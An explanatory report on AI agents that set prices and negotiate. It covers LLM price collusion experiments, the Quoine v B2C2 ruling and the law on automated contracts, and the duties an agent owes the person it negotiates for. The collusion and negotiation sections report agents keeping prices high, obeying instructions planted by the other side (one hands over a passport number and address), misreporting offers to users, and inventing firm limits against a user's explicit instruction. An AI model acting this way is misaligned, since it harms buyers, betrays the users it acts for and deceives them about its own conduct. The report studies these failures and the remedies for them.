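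The experimenters then either removed the pressure or wiped the sellers' memories and chat. In both cases, the price stayed the same for ten more simulated hours. Sellers without memories copied it from the public record of trades. Collusion was unusually easy to maintain in this market because each seller had only one lot an hour and could not gain by undercutting. Still, the result suggests that deleting an agent's memory may not restore competition if the old prices remain visible.

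### Why silent matching is usually lawful

Competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, not high prices themselves. In the United States, a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. A petrol station owner who sees and matches the price across the road has usually done nothing illegal, even if both stations earn more as a result.

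Anthropic's two conditions fall on different sides of this line. If human managers had written the messages about minimum prices, prosecutors would have clear evidence of a cartel. Because agents wrote them, a court would first have to decide whether the messages count as the companies' own acts. When agents match prices silently, there is no agreement to find, and the owners may not know that their agents have stopped competing. Fish and colleagues give the example of a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether using it would lead to collusion. ChatGPT says no, although the GPT-4 agents in the experiment kept prices high.

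Collusion is easier to prosecute when competitors share pricing software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their leases and used its recommendations to align their rents. In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents. Any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor would check that it complied.

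Keppo and colleagues see some support for the government's theory in their experiment. Two sellers that could see each other's past prices charged 22% more than the competitive price. When only one could see the other's, the increase was 7%. However, the experiment used rivals' past prices, which are public in many real markets.

Two state laws have gone further than the settlement. New York's, which took effect in December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners to coordinate rents. California's AB 325 took effect in January 2026 and covers all industries. It prohibits both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade and pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the companies acted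 independently.

California's rule on shared algorithms still applies only if there is an agreement. If two shops separately use a language model, tell it to maximise profit and let it read public prices, it is not obvious that they have made one.

### How well the laboratory results hold up

Sceptics point out that these markets are simple, have few sellers and often run identical agents. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers to see when collusion broke down. Most of their agents ran on a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and they repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They instructed patient agents to value future profits and impatient agents to maximise only the current round's profit.

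| Sellers | Price above competitive level, DeepSeek | Price above competitive level, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% | 36% |
| Only one sees the other's prices | 7% | 42% |
| Two patient, different model sizes | 21% | Not tested |
| Three patient | 36% | Not tested |
| Four patient | 11% | Not tested |
| Five patient | 3% | Not tested |

Prices rose less with both models when the sellers differed from one another, but GPT-5-mini's prices still stayed far above the competitive level. The DeepSeek results suggest that five sellers are enough to prevent silent collusion. That does not hold for agents that can chat, since Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices in games with up to eight sellers.

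*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) tested the objection about identical models. Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 rounds, without communication between sellers. The competitive price was $1.33, and the price that maximized joint profit was $2.05. The table shows the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the maximum joint profit.

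| Models running the four sellers | Gain captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

Using different models did not reliably protect buyers. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped reacting, so they settled at nearly the price that would maximize their joint profit. But the market with one agent of each model was much more competitive. The individual effects of mixing models are uncertain, because most were not statistically significant once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

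Profit alone is a poor test for collusion. Sellers in the GPT markets earned less than competitive sellers would have, but only because prices had drifted so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator looking only at profits might conclude that these sellers were competing hard.

The objection that the markets are too simple is harder to test. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that random noise, if anything, made collusion worse. But real sellers also deal with changing costs, new products and customers who learn to shop elsewhere.

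Lee cites a study of real petrol stations in Germany by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. In local pairs of stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The stations used an older kind of software, so the study supports the general concern about pricing algorithms more than any particular claim about language models.

### What could stop it

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* argues that AI agents should need certification before they make market decisions. A useful test would have to cover how the agent is set up as well as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a new price every round and saw the full history of competitors' prices. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they received summaries of their own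 profits and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds. The test should also include several kinds of competitor, since Lee found that Claude behaved very differently beside Gemini than beside DeepSeek.

The cheapest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. This worked almost too well with GPT-5-mini in Keppo and colleagues' tests, where two patient agents went from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it, barely covering their costs. Garra got a weaker result from warning DeepSeek-V3.1 that someone was monitoring the market, and compared the warning with two stronger measures. Each row covers seven runs with the wording that had produced higher prices:

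| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Financial penalty | $1.51 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| An added third seller | $1.33 | $1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty reduced each agent's profit by its accumulated overcharge multiplied by the probability of detection, which rose with the market price. It worked even though the agents did not know the formula. But Garra could calculate the overcharge exactly because the demand formula was known. A regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, and could penalize a company that had unusually high costs but had not overcharged anyone. The third seller, which charged random prices around $1.47, had the largest effect, but a regulator cannot easily create a new competitor in a real market.

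Limits on shared pricing tools, like those in the RealPage settlement, can stop competitors from pooling private data, but they do little about agents that read public prices. Hiding those prices could make collusion harder, but it would also make it harder for customers to find the cheapest shop.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examines how measures used against human cartels could be applied to AI agents. Authorities often offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, but a company cannot confess to collusion it does not know about. Record-keeping is more promising, because agents that agree on minimum prices in a chat leave written evidence. Requiring companies to keep messages between their pricing agents and competitors' agents would preserve it.

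The remaining proposal is to hold companies responsible for the prices set by the agents they deploy. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This approach is easiest to apply when agents have exchanged messages, but it is unclear which company should pay when they have only watched one another's prices.

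In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up but earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers competing with it, which charged slightly less and won more customers. Punishing the company that led the price rise would therefore miss those that profited most. Targeting the most profitable company instead could penalise one that never raised its price. A duty to test and monitor pricing agents would avoid this choice because it would apply to every company that uses one.

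## Who is bound when programs make a contract: Quoine v B2C2

Before a court can hold a company to a deal its software made, it has to decide whether the deal counts as the company's own act. Lawyers call the rule for deciding this "attribution". If the deal counts, the company may still argue that it was a mistake. As far as the judges knew, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) was the first case in which anyone made that argument about contracts between trading programs.

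### How a password change led to the trades

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. A market-maker keeps an exchange active by always offering to buy and sell, and Quoine's own program did about 98% of the market-making on its exchange, using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading company, also ran an automated program there. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine got no warning, because the alert for such failures was off.
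2. Other traders gradually used up the existing orders, until hardly any remained on 19 April.
3. Two customers, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software kept calculating what it would cost them to buy the ether back at the prices on offer. With so few sellers left, the cost looked enormous. The software concluded that they might not be able to repay, and began buying ether for them at the best price available.
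4. B2C2's program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run without any price at all, so its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. With too few orders to go on, the program offered ether at about that price.
5. The exchange's software bought at that price for both customers. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate of around 0.04 bitcoin, it would have received about 12.

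The price was about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software did not check whether the customers could pay it, and spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one of them, Pulsar, which had only about 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back out of B2C2's account. But under Quoine's terms a filled order was "irreversible", so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. B2C2 also claimed that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it.

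In March 2017, Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that this statement had never become part of Quoine's agreement with its users, so Quoine had to rely mainly on the law of mistake.

### Whose knowledge counts

A bad bargain normally binds the party that made it. But under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. If the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and also behaved unconscionably, a court can set the contract aside. Both rules depend on what the other side knew or should have known, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades until the next morning.

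Four of the five judges looked instead at what the programmer knew. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. B2C2's program could do only what Boonen had written it to do, so the majority examined his state of mind when he wrote it. They also considered anything he learned between then and the contract. Otherwise, a trader could discover a fault, leave the program running to profit from it, and plead ignorance.

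The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he neither knew this nor intended to exploit it. He had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He had lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. He learned of the fault at Quoine only after the trades.

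In any case, the majority thought this was the wrong kind of mistake. They relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, believing they were old. That belief alone did not release him, even if the farmer knew about it. He could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that he took "old" to be one of the terms. Quoine's customers had likewise misjudged the circumstances by assuming that the exchange would work properly, but the price was one the programs were set to offer and accept.

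Quoine asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting in person on a trading floor, where nobody would have agreed to such a price. The majority called this artificial. The traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its own terms by cancelling them. B2C2 lost its trust claim, and the court left the amount of compensation to be decided later.

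Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Nothing in the market explained a price 250 times too high, so any trader would have recognised a major error, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the windfall after that. He would have let Quoine cancel the contracts under equity, a flexible branch of the law that can also protect outsiders who have bought the goods in the meantime. B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, but B2C2 did not argue that this prevented a reversal.

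The majority thought the surprise in Boonen's email showed that he had not planned to exploit a breakdown, but Mance, in dissent, thought it showed that he knew at once that the trades were a mistake.

Mance objected that the majority's test requires impossible foresight, because a programmer would have to know in advance that only an error could produce a sale. The test may also favour a programmer who never thinks about what could go wrong, although the words "should have known" limit that advantage. An argument for the majority's test is that traders need to know whether they can spend what they have earned. Mance's test is easy to apply when the price is 250 times the market price, but would be much harder to apply at 1.5 times in a fast-moving market.

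The majority's result seems tolerable for an exchange, since the operator can put a proper cancellation rule in its terms. Mance replied that the law of mistake exists for people who did not plan ahead. His argument is stronger when two strangers' agents make a contract without a platform to set the rules.

### When no person chose the price

The majority's approach works because Boonen typed in the price of 10 bitcoin. He could explain in court why he chose it, and the judges could decide whether to believe him. When a language model sets the price, there may be nobody to question. One company trained the model, another may have written its standing instructions, and the user told it what to sell, but none of them chose the price.

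Suppose a bicycle buyer's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $650 instead of $65, and the seller's agent accepts. If the seller had accepted the offer himself, knowing it was a mistake, there would be no contract. But this seller learns of the offer only after his agent has accepted it. He never set the agent up to exploit mistakes, so under the majority's test he would probably keep the $650.

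Low and Mik, two legal scholars whom the judges quoted, had warned that if users of automated contracting learn of a deal only after it is done, they can never know of the other side's mistake, and the doctrine would not apply to them at all. The majority answered that it is enough for the programmer to have foreseen the type of mistake and designed the program to exploit it. That test would cover a seller who told an agent to accept any offer that looked like a typing error, but probably not one who told it to "get the best price you can", even if the agent then behaved in the same way.

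A language-model agent may also leave evidence that B2C2's program could not. Before accepting the $650, the seller's agent might note in its reasoning that the buyer has probably misplaced a decimal point. Courts often treat a principal as knowing what a human agent learns on the job, but the *Quoine* majority considered only what people knew. A court that admitted the note as evidence would also have to decide how far to trust a model's account of its own reasoning.

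The majority's rule about later knowledge would give people a reason not to supervise their agents. A seller who follows the conversation and sees the $650 offer knows about the mistake and could lose the sale, while a seller who is asleep would keep the money.

Randomness is only part of the difficulty, because even if a developer sets a language model to give nearly the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, no person has chosen the price. The majority confined their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to such a computer because it does not depend on what a programmer thought. For example, a reasonable person would see that a price of $650 for a ten-year-old bicycle in need of repair was a mistake.

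### Contracts that no person reviewed

All five judges accepted that programs can make contracts. English courts had already reached that conclusion about simpler machines. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. In 2007, the High Court applied similar reasoning to insurers whose software priced and issued policies. The insurers had to honour a policy even if they did not yet know it existed.

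The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, made this principle a written rule. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can be any automated means of starting an action or responding to a message without a person's review. The definition is broad enough to cover both a simple ordering system and a language model.

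The 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts has a similar rule for trade between businesses in different countries. Under article 12, a contract is not invalid merely because nobody reviewed what the automated systems did. By 2017, only eighteen countries had signed the convention, none of them a major Western power, according to *U.N. Convention on Electronic Contracting* (2017). But more than 30 states have put the convention's main rules into their own law.

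Both texts also help people who make a mistake when dealing with a machine. Suppose a café owner wants 10 bags of coffee but types 1,000 on a roaster's website. If the site gave her no chance to correct the number, she can withdraw the order, provided she notifies the roaster promptly and has not benefited from the coffee. These rules do not help her if she asks her own agent for 10 bags and the agent orders 1,000, because they cover only errors made by a person.

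### The UN's model law, article by article

UNCITRAL, the UN commission that drafts model rules for international trade, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide explaining what each article would do. The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, so it applies to language models. The café owner's order for 1,000 bags shows how its main articles would work.

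Under article 5, which covers legal recognition, the roaster's contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the order. A court could still refuse to enforce it for another reason, such as a law that requires human approval.

**Attribution (article 7).** If the two sides have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated messages, that procedure applies. Otherwise a message is attributed to the person who used the system to send it. To identify this person, a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the order. All three point to the café owner, even if another company hosts the agent. She cannot deny that the order was hers merely because it was unexpected.

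Attribution does not decide whether she has to pay. Article 7 leaves the consequences to other law, including the law of mistake.

The Model Law has no article on knowledge and intent. The drafters considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put to use, much as the *Quoine* majority inferred B2C2's. They dropped it because countries' requirements vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

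**Unexpected actions (article 8).** This article is optional, because some drafters feared that it would interfere with national contract law. It would prevent the roaster from relying on the order if two conditions are met:

- the café owner could not reasonably have expected her agent to place it
- the roaster knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it

If the café has ordered 10 bags every month for years, the roaster should probably have realised that something was wrong. If the café is a new customer and the roaster regularly sells 1,000 bags at a time, the café has to pay.

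The first condition may be a problem for users of language models. These models are known to make mistakes, so a roaster could argue that the owner should have expected one. The protection would then be weakest for users of the least reliable agents. A court could avoid this by asking whether she should have expected an order of this size, rather than just some error.

Article 8 would not clearly have settled *Quoine*. Nobody at B2C2 could have known of the trades at midnight, but a trader watching the screen would have seen the error at once. UNCITRAL's guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation" as the party, which could mean either someone unaware of the trades or someone watching them. Any agreement between the parties also overrides the article, so B2C2 could have pointed to the exchange's rule that filled orders were irreversible.

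### What companies can do while the law is not in force

No state is known to have enacted the Model Law. Its 1996 predecessor on electronic commerce became law in more than 90 states, so the new one may also spread. A separate model law for the Commonwealth is meant to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

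In the meantime, businesses can write similar rules into their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, drafted terms for this purpose. Their working draft, a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, includes three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose that the café and the roaster have agreed in writing that their systems may trade up to 2,000 bags at a time, that the owner set her agent's limit at 10, and that she has never ordered more than that:

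| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Is the order for 1,000 bags unexpected? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits in the contract | No |
| is one the parties could not reasonably expect | Probably |
| departs from the limits the user set | Yes |

The first definition is easiest to apply, because both sides can read the contract. The third protects the café owner best, but the roaster cannot see her settings. If the price of coffee fell after the order, she could claim that she had only wanted 10 bags, and the roaster would need her agent's records to disprove it.

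The draft also lets the parties list which systems they may use. If the café owner used one not on the list, she might have to accept the orders it placed, compensate the roaster for any loss and give up the right to call an outcome unexpected.

### Four theories of who should pay

Legal scholars have disagreed for decades about what a software agent is in law. Balke and Eymann (2008), in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents*, compared three answers: a tool, an agent under the law of agency, and a legal person. A fourth, strict responsibility, assigns the risk to whoever deployed the agent and does not depend on what the agent is. The theories give different results for the $15,000 order:

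| Theory | The roaster had no reason to doubt the order | The roaster knew it was an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The owner pays | The owner can escape |
| Agent under agency law | The owner pays only if she led the roaster to believe the agent could order so much | The owner does not pay |
| Strict responsibility | The deployer pays, however careful it was | The deployer pays, unless the law makes an exception |
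| Legal person | The agent pays, if it has any money | The agent can escape |

If the agent is treated as **a tool**, the order counts as the café owner's own message, as if she had emailed it. She has to pay, but she can use the ordinary law of mistake if the roaster knew the number was wrong. Balke and Eymann say legal authors accept this view most widely. It gives users a strong reason to keep their agents under control. They also call it harsh, because it can bind people to messages that nobody intended. The theory fits an email program better than an agent that chooses its own terms, because the owner never had the number 1,000 in mind to pass on.

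**An agent under agency law.** If the café owner had told a human buyer to order 10 bags, the buyer would have no authority to order 1,000. The owner would still have to pay if her own conduct had led the roaster to believe the buyer had that authority, for example if she had written that the buyer handled all the café's orders. This theory is attractive because it depends on what the owner allowed and what the roaster could see. Signed proof of an agent's authority could make both easier to establish.

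However, agency law assumes that the agent is a legal person who can accept the job and understand its consequences. A seller can usually claim against a human agent who acted without authority, but the roaster cannot sue a program, and the café owner cannot recover her loss from it. The legal scholar Ian Kerr suggested borrowing only the rules that govern the principal and the outsider. Balke and Eymann thought this left too much unanswered and concluded that agency law, as it then stood, could not apply to software.

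**Strict responsibility of the deployer.** Under this rule, the party that put the agent into service bears the loss, even if it took every reasonable precaution. If the owner set up the agent herself, she pays. If a company chose the model, wrote its instructions and ran it for her, the company might have to pay instead. It can test the agent, fix the fault for all its customers and spread the cost among them. But it would need some defence against customers who regret a purchase and blame the software. The roaster would also have no reason to question a strange order unless the rule made an exception for obvious errors.

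The agent could be **a legal person** and owe the $15,000 itself, much as a company owes its own debts. This would limit the café owner's risk, but the roaster would be paid only if the agent had money or insurance. Xiong and colleagues found that most agents in an open registry were empty placeholders, from which a seller would have little hope of collecting $15,000. It is also unclear what exactly the legal person would be, since a program can run as many copies on machines with different owners. Balke and Eymann considered a public register linking each agent to its principal, but doubted that it would be worth the cost. UNCITRAL rejects legal personality and treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own.

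The tool theory, with an exception like article 8, probably gives the best result for this order. The café owner can prevent the error by capping her agent's spending at $500, and the roaster can prevent it by asking for confirmation of any order 100 times the usual size. If she has to pay unless the roaster should have noticed the error, both have a reason to take these easy precautions. Agency law would require more of sellers, who would have to check the authority behind every large order.

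This combination works less well if the company that supplied the agent caused the error, because the café owner would have to pay the roaster and then try to recover the money from that company.

### What the suppliers' terms provide

Her chance of recovering it depends largely on the supplier's terms of service. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The companies consistently gave users rights in the tools' output and made users responsible for whether it was correct and lawful.

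OpenAI's terms require users to check the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's terms expressly cover actions that its systems take in other software, and put their use "solely at your own risk". Replit and Cursor require users to compensate them for certain losses or legal claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, unless they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

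None of the nine tools was built mainly for shopping or negotiation, and the terms for agents that are may differ. But the documents included OpenAI's and Anthropic's general terms, which also cover other uses of ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user has paid. If the café owner's agent ran on such an account and she had paid $60, she could recover at most $100 from Anthropic of the $14,850 she spent on unwanted coffee, unless a court refused to enforce the cap.

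Treude notes that these terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however little the user supervised it. The companies that make the tools have thus written the tool theory into their terms. The theory suits a programmer who reads each suggestion before accepting it, but is harder to defend when an agent carries out many steps alone. The terms are also long legal documents that users may see only once, when they open an account, and the products seldom remind users of their obligations.

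In practice, the café owner would probably bear nearly the whole loss, because the roaster can hold her to the order and her supplier's terms block most of her claim. She might do better if she had bought the coffee for her own kitchen, because consumer law can override a seller's or supplier's terms.

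## What an agent owes its user and the other side

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how an AI agent should negotiate for a person. Two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case and still respect a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

According to a summary in Chinese by 凤凰网, the newspaper's sources also said the company was weighing "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another, how often an agent should consult its user, and how to make it sceptical of other agents without making it paranoid. Anthropic had also explored having users sign a document that states the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, likens this document to a power of attorney.

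### What human agents owe

People have negotiated for others for centuries, and the law has detailed rules for them. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law from 2006. For someone selling a bicycle on an owner's behalf, the main duties would work like this:

- Loyalty means acting for the owner's benefit. The agent can't steer the sale to a friend, and has to keep the owner's secrets.
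- Obedience means staying within the authority the owner gave. An agent told to get at least $40 can't accept $35, even if $35 is a good price.
- Care, or diligence, means doing the job competently, for instance by finding the receipt that proves the bicycle's age.
- Disclosure, or candour, means telling the owner what she would want to know, such as that a second buyer has turned up.

The agent owes the buyer much less, but it can't lie about facts. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to third parties. The comment on the rule adds that statements about what a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of fact. The association's 2006 ethics opinion gives the example of a plaintiff who insists on $200 but would take $150. Lawyers may bluff in this way because both sides expect it and neither relies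 on what the other says about its limit.

That rule binds only lawyers, but courts have set a similar limit for everyone else. In 1952, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer to get a higher rent.

Perhaps software should not have the same freedom to bluff, because the convention depends on both sides knowing it, and a language model may take "I can't go below $60" literally. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document the company uses to train the model, is stricter than the lawyers' rule. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests, and should not tell even white lies. An agent that follows the constitution has to keep its user's limit private without lying about it.

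### One sale, message by message

Suppose a woman selling a folding bicycle lets her agent accept $60 or more without asking her. The agent must consult her about any offer of at least $40 but less than $60, and refuse anything lower. She has also told it that the latch slips, that she is moving on Friday, and that nobody else has shown any interest.

The buyer's agent first asks whether everything works. If the seller's agent said yes, it would be lying about a fact, and loyalty doesn't require an agent to lie for its principal. If the buyer's agent had not asked, the law in many places would let a private seller say nothing about the latch. But a slipping latch could throw a rider, so a considerate agent would mention it anyway.

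Next, the buyer's agent asks for the lowest acceptable price. Answering "$40" would be honest but disloyal. A lawyer could say that $60 was the lowest. An agent that may not bluff can reply that the price is $75 and that it doesn't discuss limits, but it has to give this reply every time. If it truthfully said no to figures that were too low and declined to answer only when a figure was acceptable, its silence would reveal the limit.

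The buyer's agent offers $50 and asks if anyone else is interested. If the seller's agent replied that another buyer had offered $65, it would be repeating the Massachusetts landlord's lie. It could truthfully say that the owner must sell by Friday, but that would reveal something the owner told it in confidence. It can instead decline to discuss other buyers and ask for $65.

The next offer is $55, "for two minutes only". The agent now has to consult the owner. It should report the exact price and add that the deadline may be a bluff. She replies that she won't go below $58. From then on, accepting $55 would exceed the agent's authority, although that price was within her original limit.

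Finally, the buyer's agent offers $58 and states that marketplace rules require the owner's home address before any sale. The owner has approved this price, so the agent can accept. It should not send the address, because the buyer's agent has no authority to give it instructions. The most useful form of suspicion is probably to treat everything from the other side as an offer or a claim and check the claims that matter, while remaining able to close the deal.

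How hard the agent should press is a separate choice. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange among 201 employees, half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Claude Haiku with the stronger Opus raised the score about six times as much.

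The cooperative agents sometimes knowingly took a book their user ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Colleagues may well want that, but a human agent who did it without asking, even out of kindness, would be giving away the client's property. The user should therefore decide how generous the agent is, and a signed statement of the task would be a sensible place to record the choice.

### Testing agents on their duties

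Liu's benchmark, first released in July 2026 as SovereignNegotiation-Bench, turns these duties into checks that a program can run on a negotiation's records. It has 252 situations, such as a disputed internet bill, a hospital charge or a private sale. Each appears in seven versions that differ in the other side's tactics, making 1,764 scenarios in all.

The user's instructions resemble the bicycle owner's. They include a level the agent may accept without asking the user, a limit it must never cross, and sometimes a document it may share only with consent. The agent can make an offer, share evidence, escalate a complaint or ask the user, and has at most ten turns. In 30% of the scenarios, the user tightens the limit during the negotiation. In 10%, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

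A fixed program plays the other side and makes larger concessions when the agent shares relevant evidence, such as a receipt. If the agent reveals its user's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and doesn't change its offer. One agent wrote to an internet provider that its client would settle for $165 but would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and it got $145.

To count as a "faithful success", an agent has to reach the right outcome without crossing the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. Liu tested 17 models with downloadable weights on 1,435 of the scenarios. The table compares four of them with a careful hand-written program:

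| Agent | Faithful success | Deals reached | Revealed the limit | Accepted less than the limit | Obeyed a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 2% | 1% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 33% | 5% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% | 3% | 30% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% | 3% | 40% |

The last column covers only negotiations in which the other side planted an instruction. In one, the other side claimed that a compliance check required the client's passport number and address, and a smaller Gemma model supplied both.

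Across all 17 models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one of the three duties. Most models stayed within their user's limit far more often than they kept it secret. Revealing the limit can hurt the user. When Liu changed the hand-written program's messages to include one sentence disclosing the limit, the program's average share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero.

That loss is a worst case, because Liu's program exploits every disclosure, whereas today's language models often fail to use a limit they have learned. Liu did not test the best models of late 2026 and ran the tested models with little or no reasoning. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the leading agents, but the method would work on those agents too.

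Planted instructions lowered faithful success by 12 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterpart, while false deadlines and invented company rules made almost no difference. When a company falsely claimed that its offer was final and could not be appealed, agents escalated in only 56% of cases. Diligence matters, as simple programs that never shared evidence or escalated succeeded in only 13% to 15% of scenarios.

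Liu also tried three remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of duties to its instructions made no clear difference. More cautious instructions reduced breaches, but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. Ordinary code designed to block unauthorised acceptances stopped nearly all of them, but the model still revealed secrets in its messages, which the code didn't check.

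### When to ask the user

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. The company trains Claude on ambiguous tasks and rewards it for pausing rather than guessing. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

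In Claude's coding tool, users can also approve a whole plan before work begins. A negotiation is harder to plan because it depends on what the other side does. The bicycle owner's instructions are a workable substitute because they cover the clear cases in advance and leave her to decide only on offers from $40 up to $60.

Her consent protects her only if the agent tells her the truth. In the 11,200 negotiations that Pan and colleagues ran, a user could talk to their own agent but could not see the messages between the two agents. Another model read both conversations afterwards and looked for false or misleading statements, invented urgency and similar misconduct. The rates varied enormously:

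| Agent's model | Misconduct towards its user | Towards the counterpart, no user present | Towards the counterpart, user present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.3% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 15.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Average of all eight models | 14.3% | 2.6% | 5.5% |

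The most common problem was misreporting. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another user had written only "I'll leave it to you". The agent replied that it would make a counteroffer, but it accepted the other side's proposal instead and blamed "the system".

Negotiations with a user present also lasted longer, which gave agents more chances to misbehave, but the extra length explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the counterpart. The two OpenAI agents in the table may have had some advantage, because one OpenAI model judged the conversations and another, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the users, though a DeepSeek model also had a low rate.

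Agents with a user also presented a preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17.4% of negotiations compared with 2.9% for agents without one. One user told the agent that a figure was a goal, not a limit, and warned it not to make up a tougher one. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". It had disobeyed a direct instruction, even if a lawyer might regard the claim as an ordinary bluff, and it risked losing a deal the user would have accepted.

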